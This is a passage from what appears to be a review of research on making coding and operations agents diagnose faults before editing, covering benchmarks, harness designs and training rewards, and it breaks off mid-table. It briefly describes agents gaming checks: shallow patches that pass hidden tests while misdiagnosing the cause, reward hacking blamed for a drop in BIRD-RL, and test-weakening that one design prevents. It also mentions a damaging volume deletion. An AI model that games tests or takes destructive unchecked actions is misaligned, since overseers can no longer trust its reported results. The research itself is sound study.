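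The nearest software equivalents are less complete. One of SWE-Explore's scores counts only the first 500 lines that an agent returns, so a long irrelevant passage leaves less room for relevant code. Cloud-OpsBench reports queries and computing costs but doesn't deduct them from the score. Hwang and Won did penalize tests, but on simulated devices. A benchmark for operations agents could deduct points for the time a check takes and the load it puts on the system. It could deduct more for a restart, which may destroy evidence, than for reading a log.

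### Four runs scored under each design

The checkout example shows how far the designs can disagree. Suppose a new hidden test runs the migration script on a price of 12,50 and then checks that the checkout page loads. An older test checks that the script still reads 1,250.00 correctly. Four agents attempt the task:

- **Run 1, right cause, fixed.** The agent reads the error log, the basket function and the migration script. It spots the decimal comma and corrects the script, but never checks whether the crashing product used to have a price.
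- **Run 2, right cause, not fixed.** The agent also finds the old price in the backup and tries the script on a sample. Its repair turns every comma into a point, which breaks 1,250.00.
- **Run 3, wrong cause, tests pass.** The agent reads the log and the basket function, decides that the page should accept unpriced products, and adds the guard.
- **Run 4, wrong cause, not fixed.** The agent reads the log, the backup and both pieces of code, but overlooks the decimal comma. It decides that someone deleted the prices by hand and restores them without changing the script.

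For the evidence score, the agent must establish that the price is empty, that it existed last week and that the script blanks prices like 12,50. Reading the script's conversion code is enough to establish the last. For the search score, each agent returns what it read, and the relevant code is 20 lines of the basket function and 30 lines of the script. Time is counted as one minute for each thing read and five minutes for running the script.

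The text score is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the agent's answer. The reference is "The checkout page crashed because the migration script blanked prices with decimal commas", which has 13 words. In runs 1 and 2, the agent answers, "The migration script erases any price written like 12,50", which matches 3 words. In run 3, it answers, "The checkout page crashed because the basket function cannot handle products with empty prices", which matches 8. In run 4, it answers, "The checkout page crashed because a member of staff deleted the prices", which matches 7.

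| Run | Hidden tests | Evidence found | Relevant lines found | Words matched | Diagnosis and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 2 of 3 | 100% | 23% | Right, 3 minutes |
| 2 | Fail | 3 of 3 | 100% | 23% | Right, 9 minutes |
| 3 | Pass | 1 of 3 | 40% | 62% | Wrong, 2 minutes |
| 4 | Fail | 3 of 3 | 100% | 54% | Wrong, 4 minutes |

The hidden tests can't distinguish run 1 from run 3, although run 3 gives products away. Evidence and search scores can't distinguish run 2 from run 4, because both agents saw everything they needed, though only one understood it. The text score ranks both wrong answers above the right ones. Cost alone would favour run 3, the least careful investigation. Combining the hidden tests with a judgement of the stated cause would distinguish all four runs, and the evidence score would also show that the agent in run 1 skipped a useful check.

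### Why reads per edit is a poor target

Counting an agent's actions takes much less work than drawing up evidence graphs. A sudden drop in the number of files an agent reads per file it edits, like the one in Laurenzo's logs, is a useful warning sign.

The number has several faults as a target. It gives the same credit for reading a decisive file as for opening an irrelevant one, and an agent can raise it by rereading the same file. It is also undefined when an agent makes no edits, which is the correct outcome if nothing needs changing.

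Results from Cloud-OpsBench show that the number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of how well it investigates. On OnlineBoutique, Qwen3-8B averaged 15.8 steps but collected complete evidence in only 19 percent of cases, partly because 45 percent of its queries repeated earlier ones. GLM-5.1 averaged 7.8 steps and collected complete evidence in 65 percent of cases. GPT-5 averaged 5.6 steps and rarely repeated a query, but it collected complete evidence in only 39 percent of cases because it often stopped too soon.

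### What a good benchmark would combine

Whether a fix is premature depends on what the agent knew when it first intervened, so a benchmark should score the evidence the agent had gathered by then rather than at the end of the run. An agent that adds the guard, sees blank prices keep appearing and only then checks the backup would finish with good evidence, but it would still have acted too early. The benchmark could use evidence graphs like those in Cloud-OpsBench and vary the evidence required by action. A rollback might need only evidence that the latest release is at fault, while deleting data should need much more.

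The agent should also write down the cause before repairing the fault, and a judge should grade the statement by answering specific questions about it. Having to write down the cause could make agents investigate more than they normally would. To measure that effect, researchers could drop the requirement in some runs and compare what agents checked before their first change with and without it.

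The hidden tests run after the repair should include related cases that a shallow patch would fail, such as checking that the product priced at 12,50 still costs 12,50. Some runs should start with the correct diagnosis, as in Jiang and colleagues' pilot. If an agent still can't repair the fault in those runs, better investigation alone won't be enough. The benchmark should report each result separately, because a single total could let a low cost make up for a wrong diagnosis.

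Finally, a benchmark should include some cases that need no change. Every case in Cloud-OpsBench contains a fault, so an agent that always reports one isn't penalized for it. FixedBench includes bugs that developers have already fixed, and *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to code search. In 82 of its 427 samples, the project contains no relevant code, sometimes because the researchers paired the question with the wrong project. The search tools' confidence scores were poor at identifying these samples.

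A benchmark should mix such cases with real faults and with faults that an earlier patch only partly fixed, so that an agent can't do well by always editing or by never editing. An agent that correctly leaves the code alone may have guessed, so the benchmark should also ask it for evidence, such as a test that now passes or the earlier change that fixed the bug.

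## Can instructions and tools make agents investigate first?

Developers can change how an agent investigates without retraining it, by altering its prompt, its tools or the order in which the harness lets it act. The largest measured gains come from giving the agent a good explanation of the failure. There is less evidence that telling or forcing it to look before it edits helps. In one broad comparison, agents with hand-built procedures diagnosed faults less accurately than agents that chose their own steps.

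### A plan at the first edit

*PAUSE* describes a method that steps in once per run, when the agent first tries to change the source code:

1. The agent investigates as usual. It can write scratch files and scripts that reproduce the bug without triggering the pause.
2. When the agent asks the file editor to change one of the project's source files, the harness blocks the request.
3. A second model, the planner, receives the bug report and a record of what the agent has read and run. It doesn't see the blocked edit, and it can't open files or run commands.
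4. The planner writes one plan, which names the likely root cause, the code to change and the reason for the change.
5. The harness adds the plan to the agent's conversation. The agent then continues, and may change its approach or try a similar edit.

In the main experiment, the agent was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, and the planner was OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares PAUSE with two other ways of timing the same planner's advice.

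| Method | When advice arrives | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Cost of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Never | 50.2% | 28.3% | $0 |
| LivePlan | When fixed rules detect trouble, such as repetition | 61.8% | 39.3% | $43 |
| PAUSE | At the first source edit | 65.0% | 43.0% | $50 |
| SICA | After regular reviews, if the reviewer sees a problem | 67.6% | 44.3% | $391 |

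PAUSE clearly beat the unaided agent, but its differences from LivePlan and SICA are small enough to be due to chance. Its advantage over SICA is that it costs less.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the planner's ability rather than from stopping to think again. The researchers restarted 223 failed runs from a point just before the first edit. With no plan, the agent fixed 9 of the bugs. It fixed 13 when told to reconsider its reasoning, and 12 when its own model acted as the planner. With a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol, a better model, it fixed 79.

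The researchers also tested the timing by cutting the same failed runs at different points and requesting a new plan at each. In the 161 runs where they could compare every point, plans made at the usual point, after the agent's last recorded reasoning before the first edit, rescued 56 runs. Plans made after 20 percent of the agent's actions rescued 43, and plans made after 90 percent rescued 50. The researchers think the early plans did worse because the planner had seen too little of the investigation. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In a larger comparison of 207 runs, the early plans trailed by 5.3 percentage points, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in eight if timing made no difference. The researchers also didn't try an earlier trigger in live runs.

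The planner can't look anything up, so it depends on what the agent chose to read. If the agent on the checkout page had read only the error log and the basket function, a planner might suggest finding out where the empty price came from, but it couldn't check the backup.

### An explanation of how the failure arose

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) describes FORECAST, a tool that diagnoses bugs without using a language model. It runs the tests that fail because of the bug, along with passing tests that use some of the same code, and records details such as which branches the program took, what values its variables held and which functions called which. It then lists up to ten details that best separate failing runs from passing ones, in the order they occurred. The agent receives this list, called a cause chain, at the end of the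 bug report.

In one example, a small calculator adds when it should subtract. Its cause chain shows that the program didn't find a plus sign at a certain point, and that the multiplication code then called the subtraction code, a call that happened in no passing run. The chain leads to the right function but doesn't include the faulty line, because a passing test, 1 − 0, also runs that line and gets the right answer. Each entry in the chain is a difference between runs, and FORECAST doesn't test whether removing that difference would prevent the failure.

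The researchers gave five agents the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, with and without the chains. The table shows the share of bugs fixed and the average number of tokens per run, in millions. Tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, are only a rough measure of exploration because agents also use them for editing and testing.

| Agent | Claude Haiku 4.5: fixed | Claude Haiku 4.5: tokens | Qwen3.5 27B: fixed | Qwen3.5 27B: tokens |
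|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 56.0 → 67.0% | 1.54 → 0.78 | 40.3 → 65.3% | 2.00 → 0.62 |
| SWE-agent | 53.3 → 71.3% | 3.16 → 1.74 | 23.0 → 54.3% | 2.19 → 2.84 |
| AutoCodeRover | 59.7 → 70.0% | 0.46 → 0.25 | 44.3 → 64.3% | 0.22 → 0.39 |
| RepairAgent | 44.3 → 89.3% | 0.21 → 0.15 | 16.7 → 56.7% | 0.17 → 0.18 |
| Agentless | 29.0 → 56.7% | 0.19 → 0.35 | 31.7 → 40.0% | 0.17 → 0.21 |
| All five | 48.5 → 70.9% | 1.11 → 0.66 | 31.2 → 56.1% | 0.95 → 0.85 |

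Every agent fixed significantly more bugs, whichever model it used. The effect on exploration was less consistent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, four of the five agents used between a quarter and a half fewer tokens, but with Qwen3.5 only mini-SWE-agent used fewer. Computing a chain took a median of 40 minutes of machine time per bug.

To find out what made the chains useful, Smytzek and colleagues replaced them with other information. The next table shows how many of 300 bugs Qwen3.5 fixed. The figures for no addition and for the full chain are averages of three runs.

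| Added to the bug report | mini-SWE-agent | RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118 | 52 |
| Cause chain of a different bug | 119 | 54 |
| Only the code locations in the chain | 125 | 66 |
| Output of the failing tests | 150 | not tested |
| Cause chain in random order | 150 | 96 |
| Cause chain | 198 | 173 |
| Cause chain and test output | 234 | not tested |

A chain from another bug didn't help, so the agents weren't just responding to a longer or more official-looking report. Locations alone helped little. The useful information was how the failing run differed from the others, and the order of those differences. About half of the chains the researchers checked by hand contained nothing near the fault, yet these still helped the agents. A chain can apparently narrow the search by showing what code the failure involves.

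The size of the gain may not carry over to new bugs, because FORECAST built its chains from the developers' own tests. Those tests usually don't exist when a bug report arrives, and they were also used to judge whether a patch passed. Access to them can't explain the whole effect, though, because RepairAgent could run them with or without a chain and it gained the most.

A chain also covers only the code that the tests run. For the checkout crash, FORECAST would compare a page load that has a price with one that doesn't, and report that the price was empty. Neither run would involve the migration script, so the chain could make the agent more likely to add the guard.

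Other forms of evidence have also helped. In *DDBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models short files of logs, stack traces and notes on suspicious code for 31 difficult bugs in distributed systems. The share of successful repairs rose from 31.0 to 50.0 percent. GLM 4.7, a weak model on this test, went from 9.7 to 48.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 12.9 percentage points but took 39 percent fewer steps. Accurate evidence sometimes did harm, because a failing test's output could keep even a strong model focused on the wrong layer of the system when the symptom appeared far from the fault.

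### Products that put evidence before the edit

Some commercial tools build investigation into the workflow. According to Cursor's *Finding and fixing bugs*, the company's Debug Mode starts by generating hypotheses about a bug's cause. To test them, the agent adds logging to the code and asks the user to reproduce the bug. It then uses the logs to identify the cause and makes a fix.

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, has to make a more formal prediction. Kiro's *The bug fix paradox* describes how the agent first writes down a bug condition, which defines exactly when the bug occurs, and a postcondition, which defines what should happen instead. It then reads the code, forms a hypothesis about the cause and shows all three to the user. Next it writes tests and runs them on the unfixed code. The tests for the bug should fail with the error the hypothesis predicts. If they pass, or fail in another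 way, Kiro has to rethink the hypothesis before it writes a fix. A second set of tests records how the code behaves when the bug condition doesn't hold, so Kiro can check that the fix doesn't change this behaviour.

Kiro's test can refute a wrong hypothesis, but it can also confirm one that stops short of the root cause. Suppose Kiro's hypothesis for the checkout crash is that the basket function can't handle an empty price. A test with an empty price would crash on the unfixed code, as predicted, and pass once the guard was added. The user's review offers better protection, because a user asked what should happen when a price is empty might answer that no price should ever be empty. Debug Mode's logs would likewise show the empty value, but they would reveal the migration only if one of the hypotheses concerned where the price came from.

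Neither company's description includes measurements. The closest independent test of an enforced rule is *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026), which compared two agents on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. One had an ordinary shell and was prompted to observe the program before editing. The other had an interactive debugger, which can pause a program and show its variables, and the harness locked its editing tool until it had used the debugger successfully. The harness locked the tool again each time the agent's context was summarised and restarted.

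The agent with the shell fixed 56.7 percent of the bugs with either of two open models. The agent with the debugger and the lock fixed 49.6 percent with Nemotron-3-Ultra and 40.3 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. This doesn't prove that the lock lowered the fix rate, since the agents also had different tools. Magnuson and colleagues added the lock because the debugger agent edited blindly in early runs, and they report that it reduced blind editing. But any successful debugger command opened the lock, even if its result was unrelated to the bug's cause.

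Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, come closer to separating the effect of the instruction from that of the tools. They planted single-line faults in short programs, rewrote the programs to make them less familiar, and asked three models to name the faulty line. Without tools, the models found 96.7 to 99.9 percent of the faults in the rewritten programs. Optional tools for running and debugging the code added 1.5 percentage points for Luna 6 and 1.3 for Qwen 3.8. Telling the models to use the tools before deciding added at most another 0.6 points for any model. With that instruction, the models used about 15 to 27 times as many tokens as they did without tools.

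These programs left little room for improvement, and their faults were visible in the code, unlike the cause of the checkout crash. The experiment does show that capable models will run code when it helps, without being told to. Given the choice, they used the step-by-step debugger in at most 6.2 percent of runs on the rewritten programs. In the rest, they ran short scripts or answered from the source code alone.

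How a tool presents its evidence can greatly affect how many faults an agent repairs. On small programming tasks, *InspectCoder* (2025) reached a pass rate of 81.4 percent with its debugger and 76.6 percent without it. A layer of software between the model and the debugger keeps track of the program's state. Daxerer and colleagues note that removing this layer cut the share of faulty programs *InspectCoder* repaired from 67.9 to 25.7 percent.

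### Diagnoses that require runtime evidence

*SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a pilot study of reproduction tests, in which mini-SWE-agent edited code until it passed a test written by one of three specialised tools. The agent fixed 71 to 73 of 100 bugs with these tests, and 74 when it wrote its own.

Some of the tests covered only part of the problem. In one Django bug, Chinese text appeared as escape codes on two kinds of page. The generated test checked only one kind, so the agent fixed only that one. Other tests were wrong, and depending on the tool, 30 to 58 of the 100 still failed on the developers' correct fix. A cause chain built from a wrong test would explain the wrong failure.

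SWE-Doctor, the system they built in response, uses tests as evidence instead of as a target. A model lists each behaviour that the bug report asks for and writes a test for it. A debugging agent then runs the tests, inspects the program's values and records the suspected location of the fault, how the failure spreads and the supporting evidence. If the agent submits a diagnosis before it has observed the program running, the harness rejects it and sends the agent back to observe the program. An ordinary mini-SWE-agent then receives the diagnoses and writes the patch, but doesn't have to follow them.

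Averaged over five models, SWE-Doctor fixed 75.7 percent of the bugs from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7 percent for mini-SWE-agent alone. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it fixed 59.4 percent, compared with 50.5 percent. The cost per bug rose from $0.23 to $0.43 on Verified and from $0.52 to $0.64 on Pro.

To see which parts of the system helped, the researchers ran reduced versions on 50 of the harder bugs. The full system fixed 28, a version without the diagnosis stage fixed 24, and mini-SWE-agent fixed 22. A difference of four bugs is weak evidence for the diagnosis stage. The experiment also removed the whole stage, so it can't show how much the rule against unsupported diagnoses contributed.

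### Simple harnesses against hand-built procedures

For faults in live systems, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, found that procedures designed by experts did worse than very simple harnesses. They collected 90 incidents from eight public datasets and asked each method to name the faulty component. They tested three simple harnesses:

- **One-shot** gives the model a package of evidence, selected by fixed rules, and asks for an answer in a single call.
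- **SQL agent** lets the model write its own database queries over the logs and measurements.
- **Codex** lets the model write and run its own analysis code.

They compared these with five published agents whose designers had fixed parts of the investigation in advance. To measure how much was fixed, they calculated a ratio for each incident and averaged it:

prescribed-call ratio = model calls that the program makes at fixed points / all model calls

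| Method | Correct component named first | Prescribed-call ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.2% | 0 |
| SQL agent | 72.8% | 0 |
| One-shot | 65.3% | 0 |
| FoA | 53.3% | 0.51 |
| RCAgent | 49.3% | 0.35 |
| RCA-Agent | 43.3% | 0.29 |
| DecompRCA | 28.5% | 1.00 |
| mABC | 15.6% | at least 0.10 |

The accuracy figures are averages over three mid-priced models, except for Codex and mABC, which each ran on only two. NSigma, a statistical method that uses no language model, scored 38.9 percent, higher than two of the published agents.

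One incident shows how an agent following a procedure can miss the evidence. A configuration fault had stopped a shop's inventory service from receiving requests. The inventory service logged no errors, but the cart service, which depended on it, logged "Connection refused" hundreds of times. The SQL agent saw that the cart was failing, searched the logs, found the refused connections and confirmed that requests to the inventory service had dropped to zero. FoA matched the incident to a generic procedure with no step for reading logs, and named the cart service as the cause. mABC followed the chain of calls and examined only the requests that each service received, so it couldn't detect that the inventory service had stopped receiving any.

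The comparison has some weaknesses. Bi and colleagues had to rebuild three of the published agents from their descriptions. They also withheld the fault type because it would have revealed the answer, but FoA was designed to use it to choose a procedure. And the ratio doesn't predict accuracy among the published agents, since FoA has more fixed calls than RCA-Agent but did better. A fairer test of whether the fixed steps cause the errors would be to remove them from one agent and change nothing else.

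### Does access to evidence matter more than the order of steps?

SWE-Doctor also follows a fixed procedure but, unlike the one tested on live systems, does better than a simple agent. The two procedures had different effects on the evidence available to the agent. SWE-Doctor's required step gives the repairing agent information that it might not have collected and leaves it free to look further, whereas FoA's steps kept the model away from the logs.

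The one-shot harness supports this explanation. Its model couldn't choose what to read, but the package it received included the refused connections, and overall the harness beat all five published agents by at least 12 percentage points. So deciding in advance what a model reads need not be harmful if the decisive evidence is included. Free choice still has some value, because Codex, which could choose, did even better.

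Access to evidence isn't enough on its own either. In the restarted PAUSE runs, every planner read the same kind of record from the same failed runs, but plans from GPT-5.6 Sol rescued far more of those runs than plans from the agent's own model. On the live-system incidents, switching from GPT-6 Luna to the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol raised accuracy by 14 to 18 points in the SQL and Codex harnesses, even though the stronger model made fewer calls and examined fewer components. Keeping the same model and raising its reasoning effort led to more queries but raised accuracy by only 2 to 4 points.

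The evidence for enforcing an order of steps is weaker. Telling agents to gather evidence first added almost nothing in the short programs, and in FixedBench, telling them to reproduce the bug first didn't reduce unneeded edits. But no experiment here changed the order of steps while keeping the model, tools and available evidence the same. These studies also count repaired bugs or correctly named causes, not what an agent knew when it made its first edit, so a higher score could include lucky guesses.

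A required check can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve the average diagnosis, because it can prevent a rare and very damaging mistake like the PocketOS deletion. A harness could let an agent investigate in any order, but block it from deleting a storage volume until it has listed every environment that uses that volume.

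## How could training reward diagnosis before repair?

Developers could train agents to investigate by rewarding diagnosis directly, or by choosing training tasks on which guessing earns less reward. In two experiments, rewarding diagnosis made agents better at naming causes. In a third, agents given extra reward for naming bugs repaired slightly fewer problems than agents without it. None of these experiments changed the mix of tasks, but a simple calculation suggests that a small change could be enough.

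### Four reward designs

The standard reward depends only on the outcome. If o is 1 when the final patch passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise, then:

reward = o

The second design adds a grade for the diagnosis. The agent states the cause, and a program or a judge model compares it with the true cause and gives a grade d between 0 and 1. A weight w sets how much the grade counts:

reward = o + w × d

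Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, give a version that grades the evidence the agent inspected and deducts the cost of getting it:

reward = α × correct answer + β × evidence score − λ × cost

Here α, β and λ are weights. The evidence score falls if the agent opens many irrelevant items, so reading everything doesn't pay.

The four invented runs on the checkout page show what a diagnosis grade changes. The third column of the table uses a weight of 0.3, and the last column multiplies the two scores instead of adding them.

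| Run | Outcome only | Outcome + 0.3 × diagnosis | Outcome × diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: right cause, fixed | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 2: right cause, not fixed | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3: wrong cause, tests pass | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4: wrong cause, not fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many recent training experiments use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each task several times, and the update makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

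advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the four runs formed one group, the outcome-only reward would reinforce runs 1 and 3 equally. Adding 0.3 for a correct diagnosis would reinforce run 3 less, but its reward of 1.0 would still be above the group average of 0.65. It would fall below the average only if w were greater than 1, which would make a correct diagnosis worth more than passing the tests.

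Multiplying the scores avoids this problem, because only run 1 earns anything. But if every attempt at a hard task fails the tests, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing, even if some attempts found the cause. Adding the scores would still give those attempts a higher reward than the rest.

The third design rewards each check for the information it provides. Suppose the agent assigns a probability p to each possible cause. Its uncertainty, or entropy, in bits is:

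H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

reward for a check = H before the check − H after it

The agent also earns the usual reward for the outcome. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) uses a similar difference to reward questions in a product recommendation system. On the checkout page, the two explanations might start out equally likely, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If looking up the old price makes the agent 95 percent sure that something is erasing prices, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits and the agent earns 0.71 for the check.

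A misleading record that made the agent 95 percent sure of the wrong cause would also earn 0.71. Trainers who know the true cause can avoid this by measuring how much more likely the agent finds it, as *CIGPO* (2026) does for agents that read documents to answer questions:

reward for a check = log p(true answer) after − log p(true answer) before

With base-2 logarithms, the useful lookup scores 0.93 and the misleading record scores −3.32. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) also defines information gain using entropy, but trains on a measure tied to the correct answer.

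The fourth design keeps the outcome reward and changes the tasks. Some of the reports are stale, meaning that the code no longer contains the fault they describe. If u is 1 when the agent leaves the source code unchanged and 0 otherwise, then:

reward = o if the fault is present, and u if it is not

The hidden tests aren't enough on their own, because a harmless but unneeded edit would pass them. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents often make such edits, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

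### How many stale reports would be enough?

In an invented example, one agent always edits. It solves 70 percent of real bugs and earns nothing on stale reports. A second agent first checks whether the bug still exists, which costs 0.02 of reward on every task. It wrongly leaves the code alone on 5 percent of real bugs, and correctly does so on 90 percent of stale reports. If s is the share of stale reports, the average rewards are:

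always edit: 0.70 × (1 − s)

check first: 0.70 × 0.95 × (1 − s) + 0.90 × s − 0.02

Checking earns more when 0.935 × s is greater than 0.055, so when stale reports make up more than about 6 percent of tasks.

| Stale reports | Always edit | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.700 | 0.645 |
| 5% | 0.665 | 0.657 |
| 6% | 0.658 | 0.659 |
| 20% | 0.560 | 0.692 |
| 40% | 0.420 | 0.739 |

When every report describes a real fault, as in ordinary repair training, this reward teaches the agent to skip the check.

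The exact threshold depends on the invented figures and assumes that the real bugs the second agent abandons are of average difficulty. If the agent would have solved all of them, the threshold rises to 7.4 percent, and if it would have solved none, the threshold falls to 2.2 percent. Checking might also help with the repair. If it raised the success rate on the bugs the agent attempts from 70 to 76 percent, checking would be worthwhile even with no stale reports.

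Too many stale reports would teach the agent not to make repairs. If more than about 84 percent of reports are stale, an agent that never edits earns more reward than one that checks. The mixture should also include partly fixed faults, as a good benchmark does.

Standard methods for building training tasks exclude stale reports, which describe bugs that have already been fixed. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent on generated bugs, accepts a task only if its fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass after a reference patch. Trainers could turn any of these tasks into a stale report by applying the reference patch before the agent starts.

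### Experiments that paid for diagnosis

In *BIRD-RL*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison between outcome-only rewards and rewards for diagnosis. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, to repair faulty database queries. The agent receives a user's complaint, the faulty query and a description of the database, and can run its own queries before submitting a repair.

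In the last stage of training, the main version's reward was the fraction of tests its repair passed. Three other versions could also receive a reward of up to 0.2 on runs that passed no tests. The researchers then tested each version on 500 problems.

| Extra reward for runs that passed no test | Problems repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4% |
| For a query that runs and uses the right parts of the database | 42.8% |
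| For a query that runs and for naming known bugs | 42.0% |
| For a judge model's score of the steps and the solution | 41.4% |

The reward for naming bugs tests the second design most directly. A judge model compared the agent's reasoning with a list of the query's known bugs:

extra reward = 0.1 × (1 if the query runs) + 0.1 × (bugs named / known bugs)

This version repaired about 12 fewer of the 500 problems than the one with no extra reward, a difference of 2.4 percentage points. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, but a gap this small could also be due to chance.

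Their design also limits what the result shows about diagnosis. A run that passed even one test earned nothing for naming the bugs, so a repair based on a diagnosis earned no more than a lucky one that passed the same number of tests. A run that failed every test could even earn more than one that passed some. On a task with ten tests, a run that passed one would earn 0.1, while a run that passed none could earn 0.2 by naming every bug in a query that ran.

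Kwok and colleagues rewarded the evidence behind a diagnosis. In one of their tasks, a company's revenue dashboard shows $124 million instead of $127 million. No error appears, but a shifted date has caused an earlier step to use the previous day's exchange rates. The agent can inspect tables, code, logs and incident reports, and must name the faulty item. The researchers planted the fault, so they know which items connect it to the wrong total:

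evidence recall = items on that path the agent inspected / all items on that path

A correct answer counts as unsupported if its evidence recall is below one half. On average, seven commercial models answered correctly 48 percent of the time, and 18 percent of a model's correct answers were unsupported.

The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, with GRPO and a reward that included evidence recall when the answer was correct. On about 500 tasks held back from training, correct answers rose from 29.2 to 36.7 percent, and the share of correct answers that were unsupported fell from 16.3 to 5.4 percent. Teaching the model to imitate recorded solutions lowered correct answers to 17.1 percent and raised the unsupported share to 52.1 percent.

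These results are directly relevant to diagnosis, but the score didn't depend on repairing anything. The comparison also lacks a GRPO run that rewarded only the answer, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from practice on the tasks rather than from the evidence reward.

The improvement in evidence wasn't always stable either. In a related experiment, the researchers chose new tasks each round to target the model's weaknesses. The unsupported share fell from 51 to 19 percent in the second round, rose to 48 percent in the third and ended at 33 percent in the sixth.

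Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, trained an agent to diagnose faults in live server clusters. Their system splits the work between several components. The Observer plans the investigation but can't touch the cluster, the Probe runs read-only commands, and the Executor makes changes from an approved list. Of these three, the researchers trained only the Observer, a 14-billion-parameter model, and scored each of its decisions separately:

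score = 0.30 × reasoning + 0.30 × target + 0.15 × summary + 0.10 × type of action + 0.10 × format + 0.05 × confidence

A program checks the format, and a judge model grades the rest. "Target" measures whether the Observer is examining the right part of the system, and "summary" measures whether it reports specific evidence instead of speculation. The Observer loses marks if it gives a high confidence score at the start of an investigation.

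The Observer trained on 23 tasks. The table shows the system's success rate on 63 others.

| Kind of task | Number | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that something is wrong | 22 | 65.5% | 90.9% |
| Locate the faulty component | 22 | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| Identify the root cause | 12 | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Mitigate the failure | 7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The gain on root-cause tasks is about one more task solved out of 12. Repeated runs give stronger evidence. On 11 root-cause tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, the average success rate over five runs rose from 7.3 to 29.1 percent.

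The paper gives two conflicting explanations for the drop in locating faults: the trained Observer explored too much and confused several anomalies, or it stopped too early. Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in mitigation to the untrained Executor, which writes the repair commands. Seven tasks are too few to settle the question, but the result fits the SREGym runs in which agents diagnosed a failure correctly and still couldn't repair it.

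A diagnosis reward can also discourage an agent from stopping at the first cause it finds. *ORACL* (2026) trains a model to find root causes in systems made of many small services. Its reward penalizes missed causes more than false ones, and adds a further penalty if the model misses too many.

### Training one agent to test and another to repair

A reproduction test can contain part of a diagnosis, because it specifies what the program should do differently. In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to write such tests and another to repair the code. The repair agent can't change the test, so it can't weaken the test to suit its patch.

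The researchers ran each test on the faulty code, on the developers' fix and on up to eight other patches that they already knew to be right or wrong. From the last group they calculated:

balanced accuracy = (share of right patches accepted + share of wrong patches rejected) / 2

| Result of the test agent's work | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test | −0.2 |
| The test doesn't fail on the faulty code, or doesn't pass on the fix | 0 |
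| Both results are right, balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both results are right, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Both results are right, balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

Unusually long runs earned half of any positive reward.

In the checkout page example, this reward would favour an agent that had traced the cause. Suppose the developers' fix changed only the migration script. A test that loads the page with an empty price would still fail after that fix, so it would earn 0. A test that runs the script on a price of 12,50 would fail before the fix and pass after it. The reward can separate these tests only in training, where the fix is known. In normal use, the harness accepts any valid test that fails on the faulty code.

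Both agents used the same base model, Qwen3.5-35B. Before training, 22.2 percent of tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the fixed code. Training raised this to 62.2 percent. The next table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs repaired.

| Source of tests | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
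| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| Benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests written by the untrained agent led to worse results than no tests. An agent that learned to reproduce every bug before editing could therefore do worse than before if its tests checked for the wrong behaviour.

The experiment supports training agents to write better tests, but it only suggests that diagnosis before repair would help. The repair agent writes its first patch before it sees any result from the test. It earns a reward of 1.5 if that patch passes both the training test and the full official tests, and 1.0 if it succeeds only after revision. Without the extra reward for getting the first patch right, first-patch success fell from 68.3 to 66.4 percent and final success from 72.6 to 71.4 percent. Tao and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra reward led the agent to investigate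 more before editing or just to write better first guesses.

*ANTE* (2026) trains a coding agent to predict the result of a command before running it. For example, the agent should predict that a reproduction script will fail while the bug is still present. This could help the agent notice results that contradict its theory. But as with the checkout crash, a correct prediction of failure doesn't show that the theory is right.

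### Learning from diagnoses of failed attempts

An outcome reward tells the model that a long attempt failed, but not which step caused the failure. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, use the model's own analysis to find a better place to resume. Their system saves the files and the conversation after every turn. In training, the model first makes two independent attempts at each task. If both fail, it proceeds as follows:

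1. The model reads both attempts and the verifier's feedback, such as which tests failed.
2. It chooses saved points from which the task still looks solvable, and writes a new next turn for each.
3. The system restores each saved point and runs the new turn, and the model continues without further help.
4. Training reinforces the continuations that pass. The model's input during training leaves out the analysis, so it must learn to take the better step using only what an agent would know at that point.

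| Training of Qwen3.8-27B | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
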